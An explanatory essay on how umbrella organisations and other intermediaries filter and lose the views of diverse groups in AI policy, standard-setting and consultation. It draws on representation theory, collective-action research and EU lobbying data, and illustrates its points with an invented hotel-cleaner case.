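# What is lost when umbrella organisations speak for diverse groups in decisions about AI

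## Umbrella organisations and the ways outsiders give input on AI

An umbrella organisation speaks jointly for its members, which are mainly other organisations. Trade union confederations, federations of charities and many business associations have this form. In *The representative capacity of European umbrella groups*, Albareda Sanz and Fraussen give BusinessEurope and the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) as typical cases. National business federations belong to the first and national consumer groups to the second. Newspapers report that these groups "warn" or "call for" something, as if one person had spoken.

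Umbrella organisations matter for AI because the people who write its rules want outside views but cannot ask everyone. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies run AI input processes, in which they ask outsiders to help shape a rule, a standard or a model. A cleaner's or a patient's view may pass through two or three organisations before it reaches such a process, and part of it can be lost at each one.

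### Umbrella organisations and similar groups

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) is an umbrella organisation in the strict sense, because its members are unions, not individual workers. According to ETUC's *Trade Union Access to National Standardisation Committees* (2023), it represents 45 million members from 93 trade union organisations in 41 countries, plus ten European trade union federations, and speaks "with a single voice" for European workers. It is one of four organisations that the EU funds to represent a social interest in standard-setting, which brings it into the work on AI standards. Its constituency, meaning everyone it says it speaks for, members or not, is much larger than its membership, since the EU alone has roughly 200 million people in work.

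The members of a mass-membership group are individuals, so its leaders can put a question to them directly. Equity, the British performers' union, asked its film and television members whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to win protection against AI. IBC, a broadcasting trade outlet, reported that 99.6% voted to refuse, in an indicative ballot that did not authorise industrial action. Equity was negotiating with Pact, a trade body that acts as an umbrella organisation for production companies.

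Some advocacy groups have no members. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), for example, is a foundation under Dutch law, a legal form without members. One of its staff, Karolina Iwańska, sits on the Advisory Forum for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) describes the Forum as a place to bring in "the perspectives of communities most affected by AI risks". Those communities have no vote in ECNL, so it has to justify its role by its expertise and its contact with them.

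A temporary coalition forms around one demand and need not outlast it. In a letter published by ECNL (2026), more than 35 civil society organisations and researchers complained on 29 April 2026 to Lucilla Sioli, the head of the EU's AI Office, that the same Forum was months late. The signatories included single organisations as well as umbrella organisations such as BEUC, the European Disability Forum and the digital rights network EDRi. Two of the signatories could therefore represent a disabled consumer who had never heard of the letter.

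### Where outside views enter, and who decides

Standards committees turn broad legal duties into technical requirements. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, does this for the AI Act. National standards bodies vote on the text. A European standard adopted at the European Commission's request is called a harmonised standard. The Commission decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal, and once it does, a firm that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the legal duties it covers.

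Officials collect opinions through advisory bodies and consultations. The European Commission chose the Forum's 174 members from more than 700 applicants. They advise the Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, but neither has to follow the advice. The Commission's *Towards a reinforced culture of consultation and dialogue* (2002) had already promised interested parties "a voice, but not a vote". When organisations lobby, they approach officials and legislators on their own initiative, and the legislators decide.

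The remaining routes collect input from individuals. In public deliberation, organisers recruit members of the public and give them time and information to discuss a question, and whoever commissioned the exercise decides what to do with the answer. A company may also invite the public to help draft an AI constitution, a written statement of principles for training a model, but the company decides the final text and how to use it in training. Preference data record which of several AI responses raters preferred. The developer chooses the raters and their instructions, and decides how to combine their judgements when they disagree.

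*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) examines each stage of an AI system's development, from the decision whether to build it to its behaviour in use, and finds room for collective input at every one. At present, according to the paper, a small number of decision-makers typically make the consequential choices. Every stage with input from several people also needs an aggregation rule, a procedure such as majority vote, consensus or averaging that turns many views into one result. In AI development, aggregation is often implicit or missing. The paper suggests that civil society organisations with technical expertise could stand in for the public in these choices, but it is conceptual and does not study how such intermediaries behave.

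### Why decision-makers like umbrella organisations

The most obvious advantage of consulting an umbrella organisation is that officials deal with fewer parties. An official who consults ETUC receives one position instead of up to 93 from separate union organisations, and someone else has already reconciled their views. The European Commission said in 2002 that it "particularly encourages" a coherent approach to the representation of civil society organisations at European level.

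The other two are breadth and expertise, for which the evidence is less even. Bouwen (2002), in *A Comparative Study of Business Lobbying in the European Parliament*, treated lobbying as an exchange in which officials grant access in return for information they need. Drawing on 126 interviews in and around the EU financial sector, he separated technical knowledge of the market from knowledge of what a whole sector wants, nationally or across Europe. European associations are good at supplying the Europe-wide view, because they combine positions that national associations have already combined from their member firms. Bouwen rated them below large firms on technical knowledge. Their staff have fewer resources, cover more issues and are further from the market, and a position that must pass through three layers arrives late. He studied banking and insurance more than twenty years ago, so the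 ranking may not carry over to AI, but his reasons for it are general.

Officials also seem to care how an organisation reached its position. In *Organizing Transmission Belts*, Albareda and Braun (2019) studied the access that 248 EU-level interest groups had to the Commission. Groups that decided by consensus or qualified majority had an advantage with both civil servants and Commissioners, while groups with specialised internal units had one only with civil servants. They suggest that officials take consensus as a sign that the membership stands behind the position, even where it "may imply diluted or watered-down positions". If that is right, officials give more access to organisations whose decision rules give them the most reason to drop contested points. Albareda's dissertation, *Unpacking interest groups*, describes the resulting strain on groups, which often struggle to represent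 their members and be politically active at the same time.

### From a person to a decision

In an invented case, Mirela cleans rooms in a Vienna hotel where an AI system assigns the rooms and scores her speed. She loses shifts when her score is low. She reads Romanian well but German badly, and she wants the system to give its reasons in a language she can read. A European standard on what such systems must explain could require this, but her request would have to pass through five steps to reach that standard, and it could be lost at any of them.

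1. **A person holds a preference.** Mirela complains to her sister. She does not know that a committee is writing a standard, and nobody asks her.
2. **An organisation may take it up.** If she does tell a union representative, he fills in the union's questionnaire on AI at work. It has a box for "transparency", which he ticks. The part about language has nowhere to go.
3. **An umbrella organisation merges it with other preferences.** A more careful representative writes the request out in full, and it reaches the umbrella organisation's draft. Two member unions would rather spend their bargaining power on limits to surveillance. The secretariat shortens the sentence to a call for clear explanations.
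4. **A process admits the umbrella organisation.** Had the sentence survived, somebody would still have to defend it, meeting after meeting. That takes capacity: the staff time, money, expertise, language skills and access needed to take part throughout. The umbrella organisation has one expert for several committees, and she is elsewhere in the week when the drafters discuss explanations.
5. **A decision-maker uses the result.** Or she is there and makes the case. The committee works out what translation would cost and votes the request down.

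Somebody considered what Mirela wanted and rejected it at the third and fifth links, while at the others it never came up. She ends up with the same standard either way, but her grounds for complaint are different.

### What counts as a loss

Some omission is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* lists "something that is left out" as one of seven components of representation on almost any account, and no position paper could convey all the views of 45 million people. Calling an omission a loss requires some standard for what the representative owed.

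The usual starting point is the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, whose book *The Concept of Representation* (1967) separated several things that people mean by the word. One is authorisation: who gave the representative the right to speak, and who can hold the representative to account? Another is resemblance, whether the representative is like the represented or shares their experience. A third is acting for them, which Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, quotes Pitkin as defining as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". (Pitkin also discussed symbols, as when a flag stands for a nation.)

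An umbrella organisation can do well on one of these and badly on another. ETUC's member unions authorise it, so if Mirela has joined a union she has authorised ETUC only indirectly, through that union, and if she hasn't, she has not authorised it at all. If ETUC's expert has never had a machine score her work, she doesn't closely resemble Mirela, but she may still argue well for what Mirela needs.

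A representative can act for people without always obeying them. Theorists have long disagreed about whether representatives should be delegates, who follow instructions, or trustees, who use their own judgement. Pitkin drew on both views, arguing that a representative may depart from people's wishes but that those wishes must remain "potentially there and potentially relevant". By that test, the unions that gave up the language request to get limits on surveillance may have served Mirela well, provided they knew about the request and could give her a reason, but the representative who ticked the box cannot be defended in this way.

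Pitkin took the represented as given, with interests that a representative could find out and act on. Saward thinks this misses an earlier step. For him, representation is a claim that somebody makes, and the claim includes a portrait of the people it concerns. In his scheme, a maker presents a subject to an audience as standing for an object, which is related to a referent. For example, ETUC (maker) presents itself (subject) to EU officials (audience) as standing for "European workers" (object). The referent is the actual workers, who are more varied than any portrait of them. ETUC's portrait may show Mirela as someone who wants secure hours and fair pay but leave out that she reads Romanian.

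Because a portrait of a group is a claim, the people portrayed can reject it. Saward calls this "reading back" and illustrates it with an irritated constituent who asks, "who are you to tell me what I want?" A claim can also silence people by taking over their voice or making their absence look natural. In a later work, *Making Representations*, Saward holds that acceptance by an appropriate constituency can, under certain conditions, give a claim some democratic legitimacy.

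One difficulty is that if interests take shape only when somebody portrays them, it is hard to see what there was to lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an answer from the philosopher Thomas Fossen, who distinguishes acting for someone from portraying someone as something. He argues that the represented can exist before representation and still be shaped by it. The invented case fits this answer, since Mirela's wish existed before any union campaign, while the campaign may well have created "European workers" as a body with a view on AI.

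The other difficulty is that an audience may accept an organisation as a group's representative when the group itself has not. Wendy Salkin, another philosopher, points out that an audience can make a person or organisation an informal representative simply by inviting them to stand in for a group and treating their statements as the group's own. An official can do this with an umbrella organisation without any worker hearing of it. People cannot reject a claim they do not know about, so their failure to object is weak evidence that they accept it.

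It matters whether a preference was outvoted or unheard. The political theorist Suzanne Dovi divides presence in politics into attendance, voice and voting. A preference is outvoted when someone attends, states it and votes for it, but more people vote for something else. It is unheard when nobody attends to represent it, or when nobody who attends states it. Much consultation on AI falls between the two, because participants may speak but have no vote.

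A union ballot can leave most members' views unrecorded. In June 2026, members of the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA approved a contract that lets producers use an AI performer only if it brings "significant additional value" over a live actor or a digital capture of one (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The vote was 91.4% in favour on a turnout of 19.3% (RedShark News, 2026). About 18% of eligible members therefore voted yes, fewer than 2% voted no, and the other 81% left no view on record. Those members could have voted, and many may have been content or indifferent.

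Silence is more worrying inside an umbrella organisation. Albareda Sanz and Fraussen interviewed leaders of more than thirty European umbrella organisations and found that they often took a member's silence as approval. Members with few resources are more likely to stay silent, even on issues of great importance to them, so leaders may count them as agreeing when they object.

An outvoted minority can ask for the vote count and the reasons, and try again, but people who were never heard have no such record to appeal to. Participants do sometimes notice who is missing. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting and preparatory programme that involved more than forty-five researchers, engineers and policy leaders and informed the French government's AI summit of February 2025. It lists "insufficient participatory mechanisms for communities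 most affected by AI harms" as one gap.

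## Which interests get organised and can afford to take part

An umbrella organisation can pass on only what its member organisations bring to it. People who belong to no organisation are left out at the second step of Mirela's case, before any secretariat has shortened anything. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson explained why people in some groups are much more likely than others to have no organisation. Researchers have since tried to measure the pattern he predicted and explain the exceptions.

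### Why large groups often stay unorganised

Olson (2008) explains in *Collective Action*, a short restatement of his argument, that a common interest alone gives nobody a reason to help further it. Everyone in the group enjoys a favourable law or a higher wage, including those who did nothing to win it. Before Olson, economists and political scientists often assumed that people with a common interest would act together to further it.

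To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a proposed standard would require room-assignment systems like the one in Mirela's hotel to explain their scores in the worker's own language. It would be worth €20 to each of 100,000 hotel cleaners, or €2 million in all, and would cost four software vendors €250,000 each, or €1 million in all. Either side can get its way with a €100,000 campaign if the other side does nothing.

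A vendor that pays for the whole campaign spends €100,000 to save €250,000, which is worthwhile even if the other three vendors give nothing. No cleaner would spend €100,000 to gain €20. The cleaners could each put in €1 and come out €19 ahead, but a cleaner who keeps her euro still gets the €20 if the others pay, and her euro will almost certainly not decide whether the campaign goes ahead. If all the cleaners reason this way, their campaign raises nothing and the vendors win, although the cleaners together had twice as much at stake.

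If a benefit V is shared equally among n people, one of them will pay the full cost C alone only if V/n is greater than C. This condition holds for the vendors, but each cleaner's share of the benefit is only 1/5,000 of the cost. Each vendor would still prefer another vendor to pay, but with only four firms, they can see who is holding back and bargain over it. If one firm has much more at stake than the rest, it may pay for everything while the others benefit for free, which Olson called the "exploitation of the great by the small".

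Large groups can overcome the free-rider problem with what Olson called selective incentives, which reward people who contribute or penalise those who don't. Unions have made membership a condition of employment, and professional associations offer journals, referrals and certification. These incentives are least available to the most disadvantaged people. The unemployed, for example, have no job that could depend on membership and no workplace where they meet. Olson therefore expected most consumers, taxpayers and poor people to stay unorganised, and thought that collective action generally favours people who are already well placed.

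Selective incentives also make membership a poor guide to opinion. In *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, the political scientist Jack Walker (1983) describes how two linked American associations for retired people grew from about 750,000 members in 1965 to 13 million in 1979. They attracted members with medical insurance, discounts and tours, and people who joined for the insurance may not have agreed with the associations' policies.

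Umbrella organisations are easier to organise than their members were. ETUC speaks for millions of people but has only 93 member unions, each with staff and a budget, and each large enough for the others to notice if it stops contributing. In Olson's terms it is a fairly small group. Its member unions have already done the harder work of persuading a great many individuals to pay. An umbrella organisation is therefore a good way to bring together people who are already organised, but it does little for people who are not.

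Group size may matter less than Olson thought. *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) models groups that compete for a prize. Each person does less as the group grows, but the group's total effort can still rise if further effort gets harder quickly enough for each person. Most people can spare a first hour a week more easily than a tenth hour. If a 1% increase in someone's effort makes further effort at least 1% more of a burden, larger groups are more likely to win, even when members must divide the prize. When one member's gain takes nothing from another's, as with a legal right, large groups can have the advantage even if the burden rises more slowly.

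In a simple version of this model, costs rise with the square of effort, and a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. With the invented figures above, the cleaners would win about 59% of the time, although each would do less than a ten-thousandth of what a vendor does. This result depends on the assumption that the first moment of effort costs nothing, so everybody does a little. A real cleaner would first have to find out that a committee was writing a standard, which could easily be more trouble than €20 is worth. The model seems to better describe what happens once somebody has made taking part almost effortless, as Mirela's union could have done with a better questionnaire.

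### The upper-class accent

Olson was arguing against the pluralists, who thought that competing groups would keep one another roughly balanced. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider had already attacked them in *The Semisovereign People* (1960), writing that in the pluralist heaven "the heavenly chorus sings with an upper-class accent". He guessed that about 90% of people could not get into what he called the pressure system. The American Prospect's *Pressure Elite* (1992) quotes that estimate but gives the pluralists some credit, because in the 1950s unions represented about a third of American non-farm workers and had enormous power in Congress.

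In *Louder Chorus -- Same Accent*, Schlozman, Jones and colleagues (2014) checked Schattschneider's claim against directories of organisations with an office or a hired lobbyist in Washington. The number of organisations rose from 7,925 in 1991 to 14,351 in 2011. Business interests were a majority in every year the researchers examined. Unions and organisations for the poor, for benefit recipients and for social welfare together never made up more than 3% of the total, even though this count included every union, even those of well-educated professionals.

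| Type of organisation | Share of organisations, 2011 | Share of lobbying spending, 2010–11 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 36.6% | 55% |
| Trade and other business associations | 10.2% | 19% |
| Occupational associations | 5.4% | 5% |
| Public interest groups | 4.4% | 2% |
| Identity groups (such as ethnic, religious, women's and older people's groups) | 3.6% | 2% |
| Social welfare or the poor | 1.1% | under 1% |
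| Unions | 0.7% | 1% |

Differences in spending widened the gap. Business spent more than $5 billion on lobbying over the two years, while organisations advocating for the poor spent about $3.3 million, less than a thousandth as much. Unions and associations for the 63% of workers in non-professional, non-managerial jobs spent half as much as those for the other 37%. The United States had about as many hairdressers and cosmetologists as doctors, but only the doctors had organisations to represent them.

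Corporations are the largest category in the table. They do not face Olson's problem in the same way, because a company can hire a lobbyist without first persuading thousands of people to pay for one. Many firms speak both for themselves and through a trade association, while a hotel cleaner can at most be represented by an organisation.

One weakness of counts like these is that a union with two million members counts the same as a company with a single lobbyist. If ten unions merged, labour's share of organisations would fall even if nobody lost a representative. There is also no agreed figure for an unbiased share. The spending figures and the comparison between doctors and hairdressers are better evidence of bias than the bare majority for business. SSRC's *Unequal Political Voice in the New American Gilded Age*, a later essay by three of the same researchers, puts that majority at 52%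 of organisations in 2011.

### Groups that depend on outside money

If Olson were simply right, there should be few groups for clean air or women's rights, since such groups have huge potential memberships and little to offer that non-members cannot get. Walker surveyed more than 550 national associations in 1980 and found plenty of them. Half the citizen groups, which anyone could join whatever their occupation, dated from after 1960. (He warned that groups which had closed before 1980 were missing from the survey, and this exaggerates the growth.)

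Of the citizen groups, 89% had received outside financial help when they started, compared with 34% of groups from the profit-making sector. The help came from wealthy individuals, foundations, other associations and government agencies. Selective incentives did not explain how the citizen groups were funded. Only about 15% of them offered members insurance, and on average they earned about 1% of their income from insurance commissions and services to individuals.

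Researchers disagree about how much credit patrons deserve. *Public Interest Group Entrepreneurship and Theories of Group Mobilization* reports a survey of founders of public interest groups. Most of these groups did not begin at a patron's request, and most existed because a determined founder had set them up. This does not really contradict Walker's figures, since a founder with her own idea may still need someone else's money. It suggests that a constituency needs both a founder and a funder, and that people who work long shifts for low pay are less likely to produce a founder or know a funder.

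A funder can also change what a group works on. In *The Price of Civil Rights*, Francis (2019) argues that funders used their financial leverage over the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, to move its agenda away from its early twentieth-century campaign against lynching and mob violence and towards education. She calls this "movement capture". This is one historical case, and education was also an important cause. But it matters for representation because, on her account, the agenda changed without anyone having to outvote the people who cared most about violence.

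*Resources and Agendas*, which revisits Walker's work, notes that citizen groups rely disproportionately on individual donors and foundations. In Brussels the funder is often the EU itself. According to one count from the early 2010s, NGOs there that received EU grants drew an average of 43% of their budgets from them. These groups have to criticise an institution they depend on for money. Groups can also lose funding for reasons unrelated to their work, as civil society groups across Africa, Asia and Latin America did when the US government dismantled its aid agency, USAID, in 2025.

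### Whether the EU is unusually tilted towards business

Many researchers expected the imbalance between companies and citizens' groups to be worse in Brussels than in national capitals. Citizens' groups, unlike companies, depend on local supporters and national newspapers, and they have no common European media through which to reach people across the continent.

Berkhout, Hanegraaff and Braun (2019), in *Is the EU different*, tested this by comparing associations at EU level with those in France, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. They drew 1,785 associations from directories and parliamentary records, such as lobby registers and lists of hearing attendees. Trained students coded each association's website. Associations whose members were firms counted as business associations.

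About half the EU associations were business associations, a share similar to that in France and higher than in Britain or the Netherlands. When the researchers compared policy fields, however, they found no statistically significant difference between the EU and any of the four countries. Among both EU and national associations, business made up a much larger share in fields where the EU has exclusive powers than in those the member states control, such as health and education. The researchers therefore attribute the strong business presence in Brussels to the subjects the EU regulates. The AI Act regulates products in the single market, so it probably belongs with the subjects that attract business anywhere.

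There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The main comparison uses 90 combinations of policy field and political system, so it could easily miss a moderate difference. France has no general directory of associations, so the researchers instead used lists containing 307 business federations and 133 seats on a national council for associations, which makes a high French share of business unsurprising. The comparison also covers only associations, so it leaves out companies that lobby under their own names, the largest category in Washington.

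They also asked how well associations combined policy work with involving their members. EU associations focused more on policy than national ones did and gave their members less say. On the scale for involving members, 58% of EU associations scored in the top half, compared with 83% in Germany. The coders often disagreed about this scale, so small differences mean little. Even so, EU associations were more likely to score highly on both policy work and member involvement, as were associations with several tiers of membership, which is a point in favour of umbrella organisations. But business associations did best, and their lead was largest at EU level. If they are also better at passing their members' views upwards, a count of organisations understates their advantage.

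The tilt towards business is stronger in records of meetings than in counts of associations. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear* reported in May 2026 that only 16% of the European Commission's logged meetings involved NGOs, and that 84 of the 100 organisations with the most access represented corporate interests. The Good Lobby's *Who gets access to the EU Commission* reports that 84% of meetings held by the office of Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner in charge of simplifying EU rules, were with businesses or professional associations and 7% were with NGOs. Transparency International EU's *New data, more corporate access* counts 492 meetings that mentioned digital policy, including the AI Act. Both organisations campaign on lobbying, and getting a meeting does not mean having influence. The contrast with Berkhout and colleagues is still informative, because the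 meeting records include individual companies and show how often each organisation gets access.

### Which civil society groups get access

Access is uneven among civil society groups too. In a master's thesis, *Navigating between Access Points*, Goslicki (2024) examined 1,330 environmental and climate organisations in the EU Transparency Register, where organisations must enrol before they lobby. Groups working on AI use the same channels, though the thesis did not cover AI.

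Goslicki sorted the organisations into five types and compared how much each type used three channels that require inside knowledge: the Commission's expert groups, meetings with Commission representatives, and meetings with the heads of its departments. For each channel, she divided a type's use by the average for all five types, then added the three results. Umbrella organisations scored 7.75 and national associations 0.61.

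The first figure is a sum of three ratios, so an average type of organisation would score 3, not 1. The thesis wrongly treats it as meaning that umbrella organisations used these channels more than seven times as often as the average. Averaged over the three channels, umbrella organisations' use was about 2.6 times that of the average type, and national associations' use was about a fifth of the average. That is still roughly a thirteenfold gap. The gap was smallest for expert groups, at between four and five times, and largest for meetings with heads of department, at about 31 times.

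Goslicki made the same calculation for four channels that are easier to use, such as access badges for the European Parliament and its informal cross-party groups. Umbrella organisations scored 9.16 and national associations 1.85, a fivefold gap. Per channel, the inequality is greater in the harder channels, where inside knowledge counts, as she had originally predicted. She concluded that it was no worse there because the distance between the highest and lowest totals was about the same in both cases, but her totals cover three harder channels and four easier ones.

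Part of the gap is harmless, because national associations may prefer to lobby their own governments, and many belong to an umbrella organisation so that it will lobby in Brussels for them. The umbrella organisations in the study also coordinated work for groups that were not members. However, some national associations had decided not to join one because they might not share its positions and saw little room for dissent, and they gave up most of the access in order to keep their own position.

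### What taking part costs

A group that reaches a consultation or committee still needs the capacity to stay involved. Goslicki interviewed five policy staff from different kinds of environmental organisations, and their accounts show what this takes.

One source explained that a group's demands are most likely to reach the first draft if it gets involved early and knows which officials are writing it. The group therefore needs someone to follow the subject for months before there is anything public to respond to. A large company can also wait out delays, such as that to the AI Act's Advisory Forum, more easily than a charity whose only AI specialist is on a one-year grant.

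Citizen groups need money even to get started. Walker observed that they have to begin with a fairly large staff, because their potential members are scattered and do not know one another. A trade or professional association can run for years on a tiny budget without professional staff, because its members already have contacts and can usually get their employers to pay for travel to meetings. A volunteer who goes to Brussels to speak for hotel cleaners pays the fare and may lose a day's wages.

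A group needs technical and legal expertise to turn an objection into text that a drafter could use. Online responses to Commission consultations are limited to 4,000 characters, which leaves little room for precise amendments to a long bill, so the group needs someone who can tell which clause matters. Lawyers are a further expense. Several of the groups thought it was beyond their capacity to complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. Small groups do sometimes complain, though. Goslicki found 31 environmental groups that had done so between 2019 and 2024, and 16 of them were not even in the Transparency Register.

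Much of the drafting in Brussels happens in English, so a national association has the extra work of explaining a technical text to its members in their own language and then relaying their answer back. When the schedule is tight, relaying the answer is easier to skip than explaining the text, because no official will notice. Mirela's request could be lost at this step even if everybody involved supported it.

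Goslicki's interviews suggest what understaffed groups leave undone. National associations did not comment on the Commission's roadmaps, the early outlines of planned laws, while European associations and umbrella organisations often did. National associations also had very few meetings with senior officials. One of them frequently emailed the Commission instead and seldom received more than an automatic reply. These differences suggest that a shrinking group would cut early and continuous work first and keep occasional written responses, though comparing small and large groups at one point in time does not prove this. A small group may then appear in the official record as consulted, even though it contributed after the main choices had been made.

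Civil society groups have described a demanding role for themselves in AI policy. WISERD's *Civil society perspectives on AI in the EU* analysed 400 position papers that governments, public agencies, businesses and NGOs sent to the European Commission about its 2020 plans for AI regulation. Respondents wanted civil society to act as a watchdog, and one proposed human rights assessments throughout the life of an AI system, which would require staff for as long as the system is in use. The responses also conveyed a feeling of having been marginalised. The analysis did not measure respondents' staff or budgets, so it cannot show how many could have done the work they proposed.

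### People with no obvious organisation

Some of the people most affected by AI are in the position Olson described. Data-labelling workers, who tag images and rate text so that developers can train models, are spread over many countries. They often work for contractors on short contracts, and many work from home and never meet a colleague. Those who have organised mostly share a workplace or a city. In Nairobi in May 2023, more than 150 workers who had moderated content or labelled data for large technology companies decided to form a union, and Kenyan data labellers have since set up their own association. Neither gives them a route into ETUC, whose members are European, although European institutions write rules that affect the companies they work for.

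Welfare claimants whom software scores for fraud risk remain unorganised even though each has a great deal at stake. They have no workplace in common, many hope to stop being claimants soon, and some fear drawing attention to themselves. A claimant may not even know that a score exists. The Netherlands is a partial exception. Civil rights groups took the government to court over SyRI, a system that combined personal data to flag possible benefit fraud, and a court in The Hague stopped its use in 2020. The Landelijke Cliëntenraad, a national council that represents people who receive benefits, was among those bringing the case, and the trade union federation FNV joined in support. The council exists because Dutch law provides for it, so the state was the patron of a group that helped to defeat it in court.

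Users of AI companions, chatbots designed for friendship or romance, may be the hardest of the three to organise. They use the product alone, and some would be embarrassed to join an association of users. They can still act together for a short time. In February 2023 the company behind Replika, one such app, removed erotic conversation, and users protested in online forums, some of them in distress. The following month it restored the feature for people who had signed up before the change. The users won this as customers, without setting up an organisation, so a government had none to consult when it began regulating such products.

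## How an umbrella organisation settles on one position

Hotel cleaners whose union belongs to an umbrella organisation are better placed than data labellers or chatbot users, because their union can at least pass their views on to it. How much of those views ends up in the final text depends on how the umbrella organisation combines its members' opinions. Outsiders seldom see this process, so researchers have mostly studied it by reading the organisations' statutes and questioning the people who run them.

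Albareda and Fraussen (2023), in *The representative capacity of interest groups*, report the full results of the leader interviews mentioned earlier. They approached 58 organisations that European Commission officials had named as key contacts on EU laws passed in 2015 and 2016. Between March and December 2019 they interviewed leaders of 32 of them, 23 business groups and nine citizen groups such as the European Patients' Forum. These leaders had worked for their organisations for ten years on average. The researchers also read the organisations' statutes.

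### From a list of issues to a published text

The details vary, but the usual procedure is roughly as follows. The secretariat is the organisation's paid staff.

| Step | Who usually acts | What can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing issues | Secretariat, sometimes the board | Concerns that nobody puts on the list |
| First draft | Secretariat or a working group of interested members | Points the drafters do not know about |
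| Circulation | Secretariat sends the draft, members reply | Views of members who lack time to reply or never receive it |
| Objections | Members with the most at stake | Anything a determined member opposes |
| Compromise | A senior leader, acting as broker | The disputed sentence, or the whole paper |
| Publication | Board or executive committee | The record of who disagreed and who never replied |

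An umbrella organisation works on only a few issues because its staff is small. Greenwood and Webster (2000), in *Are EU Business Associations Governable?*, interviewed senior staff at 50 Brussels business associations in late 1998. They thought a typical association might have to follow more than 100 issues that could affect its members, so it picks a few that it expects members to care about. One national construction association chose EU social policy because the threat of a higher wage bill might get apathetic members involved.

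Many organisations leave the drafting to standing working groups, whose text often becomes the official position without needing the other members' approval. The board may check the text first, though one leader said this happened only with the more political subjects. In other organisations, the staff agree a draft with the members they think the subject concerns, then send it to everyone for a last look. By then, the members who know the subject best have settled the wording, and a small association would need a good reason to reopen it.

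Thorough consultation can take so long that an association's position arrives too late to influence the decision. Greenwood and Webster found associations with seven tiers of committees, and they repeat a Commission official's story of receiving a beautifully argued assessment of a proposal that had been adopted six months earlier. A secretariat that skips a round of consultation may be giving its members less say in the position to protect their influence.

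### Narrow, divisive and shared issues

Of the 32 leaders, 24 told Albareda and Fraussen that members' involvement depended on the issue. The researchers sorted issues into three types taken from the political scientist Mark Smith's work on the US Chamber of Commerce. Particularistic issues affect only a few members, controversial issues create winners and losers among them, and unifying issues affect them all in much the same way.

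On a particularistic issue, one that affects only some members, those members do the work and the rest stay out. The leader of one citizen group said some members were extremely involved on tobacco and not at all on food. This is efficient and gives officials expert advice, but it goes wrong when someone misjudges which members have a stake. For example, a union may need an AI system's logs to challenge a dismissal, but the clause on how long the system must keep them may look like a matter only for software specialists.

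More members take part when an issue is controversial, because nobody wants the organisation to speak against their interests. Leaders then try to broker an agreement, often by phone or in a smaller meeting. One business leader said that members agree easily on about 85% of issues and that the other 15% are difficult. If the brokering fails, the leader may delete the disputed point. Six leaders said they might drop the whole issue, as one citizen group has done with alternative medicine. Four others mentioned partial positions, in which the organisation either reports its members' differing views or states the majority's view and may name those who disagree. The leader who described the second option said it was very rare.

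Most leaders said that their organisations reached common positions easily or very easily. Unifying issues were therefore the norm, contrary to Smith's findings in the United States. This is partly because leaders choose issues on which members already agree. One organisation's statutes sort topics into prohibited, potentially problematic and unproblematic ones. In their shorter account, Albareda Sanz and Fraussen add that the agreed issues may not be the most urgent ones for the profession, industry or cause.

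This selection makes the 85% figure hard to interpret. In an invented example, members agree on 60 of 100 issues and disagree on 40. The secretariat quietly leaves out 30 of the disputed issues, so it works on 70 and finds easy agreement on 60 of them, or 86%. Its leader could truthfully say that controversy is rare, although members disagree on 40 of the original 100 issues.

### Who replies and who stays silent

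Even on unifying issues, some members participate much more than others. Leaders of 25 of the 32 organisations said their members had different or very different resources, and 20 leaders said this affected who took part. The leader of one business group estimated that 30 to 40% of its members, mostly the larger or richer ones, had the resources to follow every issue and be active on all or many positions, though some of the others presumably take part now and then. Another leader said that members with more staff and technical expertise naturally contributed more, and that the organisation did not resist this.

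Leaders often took a member's silence as approval, and mostly treated it as the member's own responsibility. One leader was "not going to babysit anybody", but would contact a member on learning of a problem. None of the 32 leaders mentioned giving weaker members an incentive to take part.

Some umbrella organisations have statutes that give more votes to members that pay more. In one citizen group, a member that pays more than 5% of all contributions has five votes, one that pays between 1% and 5% has three, and one that pays less than 1% has one. This is milder than one vote per euro, since a member paying 10% would contribute twenty times as much as one paying 0.5% but have only five times as many votes.

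The members that participate least may be the ones that most need the umbrella organisation. Greenwood and Webster found that medium-sized firms, associations of small firms and members from southern Europe had fewer other ways to be politically active. Large firms could go to the Commission themselves.

The interviews may understate disagreement. Leaders have a reason to play it down, and the researchers did not interview ordinary members, who might have contradicted them. Six leaders mentioned dropping issues, but others may do the same without having mentioned it. Commission officials had also singled out these organisations as important, perhaps because they reach positions easily, so less prominent ones may be more divided. Still, people rarely invent unflattering things about their own work, so the leaders' remarks about silence are more believable than their reports of easy consensus.

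### Serving members and influencing officials

Leaders have to satisfy both members and officials. In *The organization of business interests*, Schmitter and Streeck called the pressure from members the logic of membership and the pressure from officials the logic of influence, and argued that together they shape how an association develops.

Streeck and Hassel (2002) explain in *Interest group organization* why the preferences of members and officials often conflict. Members want the organisation to convey their demands faithfully, which is easiest when it is small and its members are alike. Officials prefer a broad organisation that moderates its demands and can persuade its members to accept a bargain. But a broad membership has more varied interests, so the common position will look diluted to each group within it.

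The two logics can also support each other. An organisation that wins concessions gives its members a reason to stay. Officials may in return treat it as its group's only representative, which leaves dissatisfied members without an alternative. If this goes too far, the organisation becomes an arm of the government or, like a "yellow" union, represents its members' opponents.

Greenwood and Webster describe a general secretary who came to a Commission meeting and said he could not respond to anything, because his members had told him not to cooperate under any circumstances. They also report that members of other associations suspected their staff of "going native" in Brussels.

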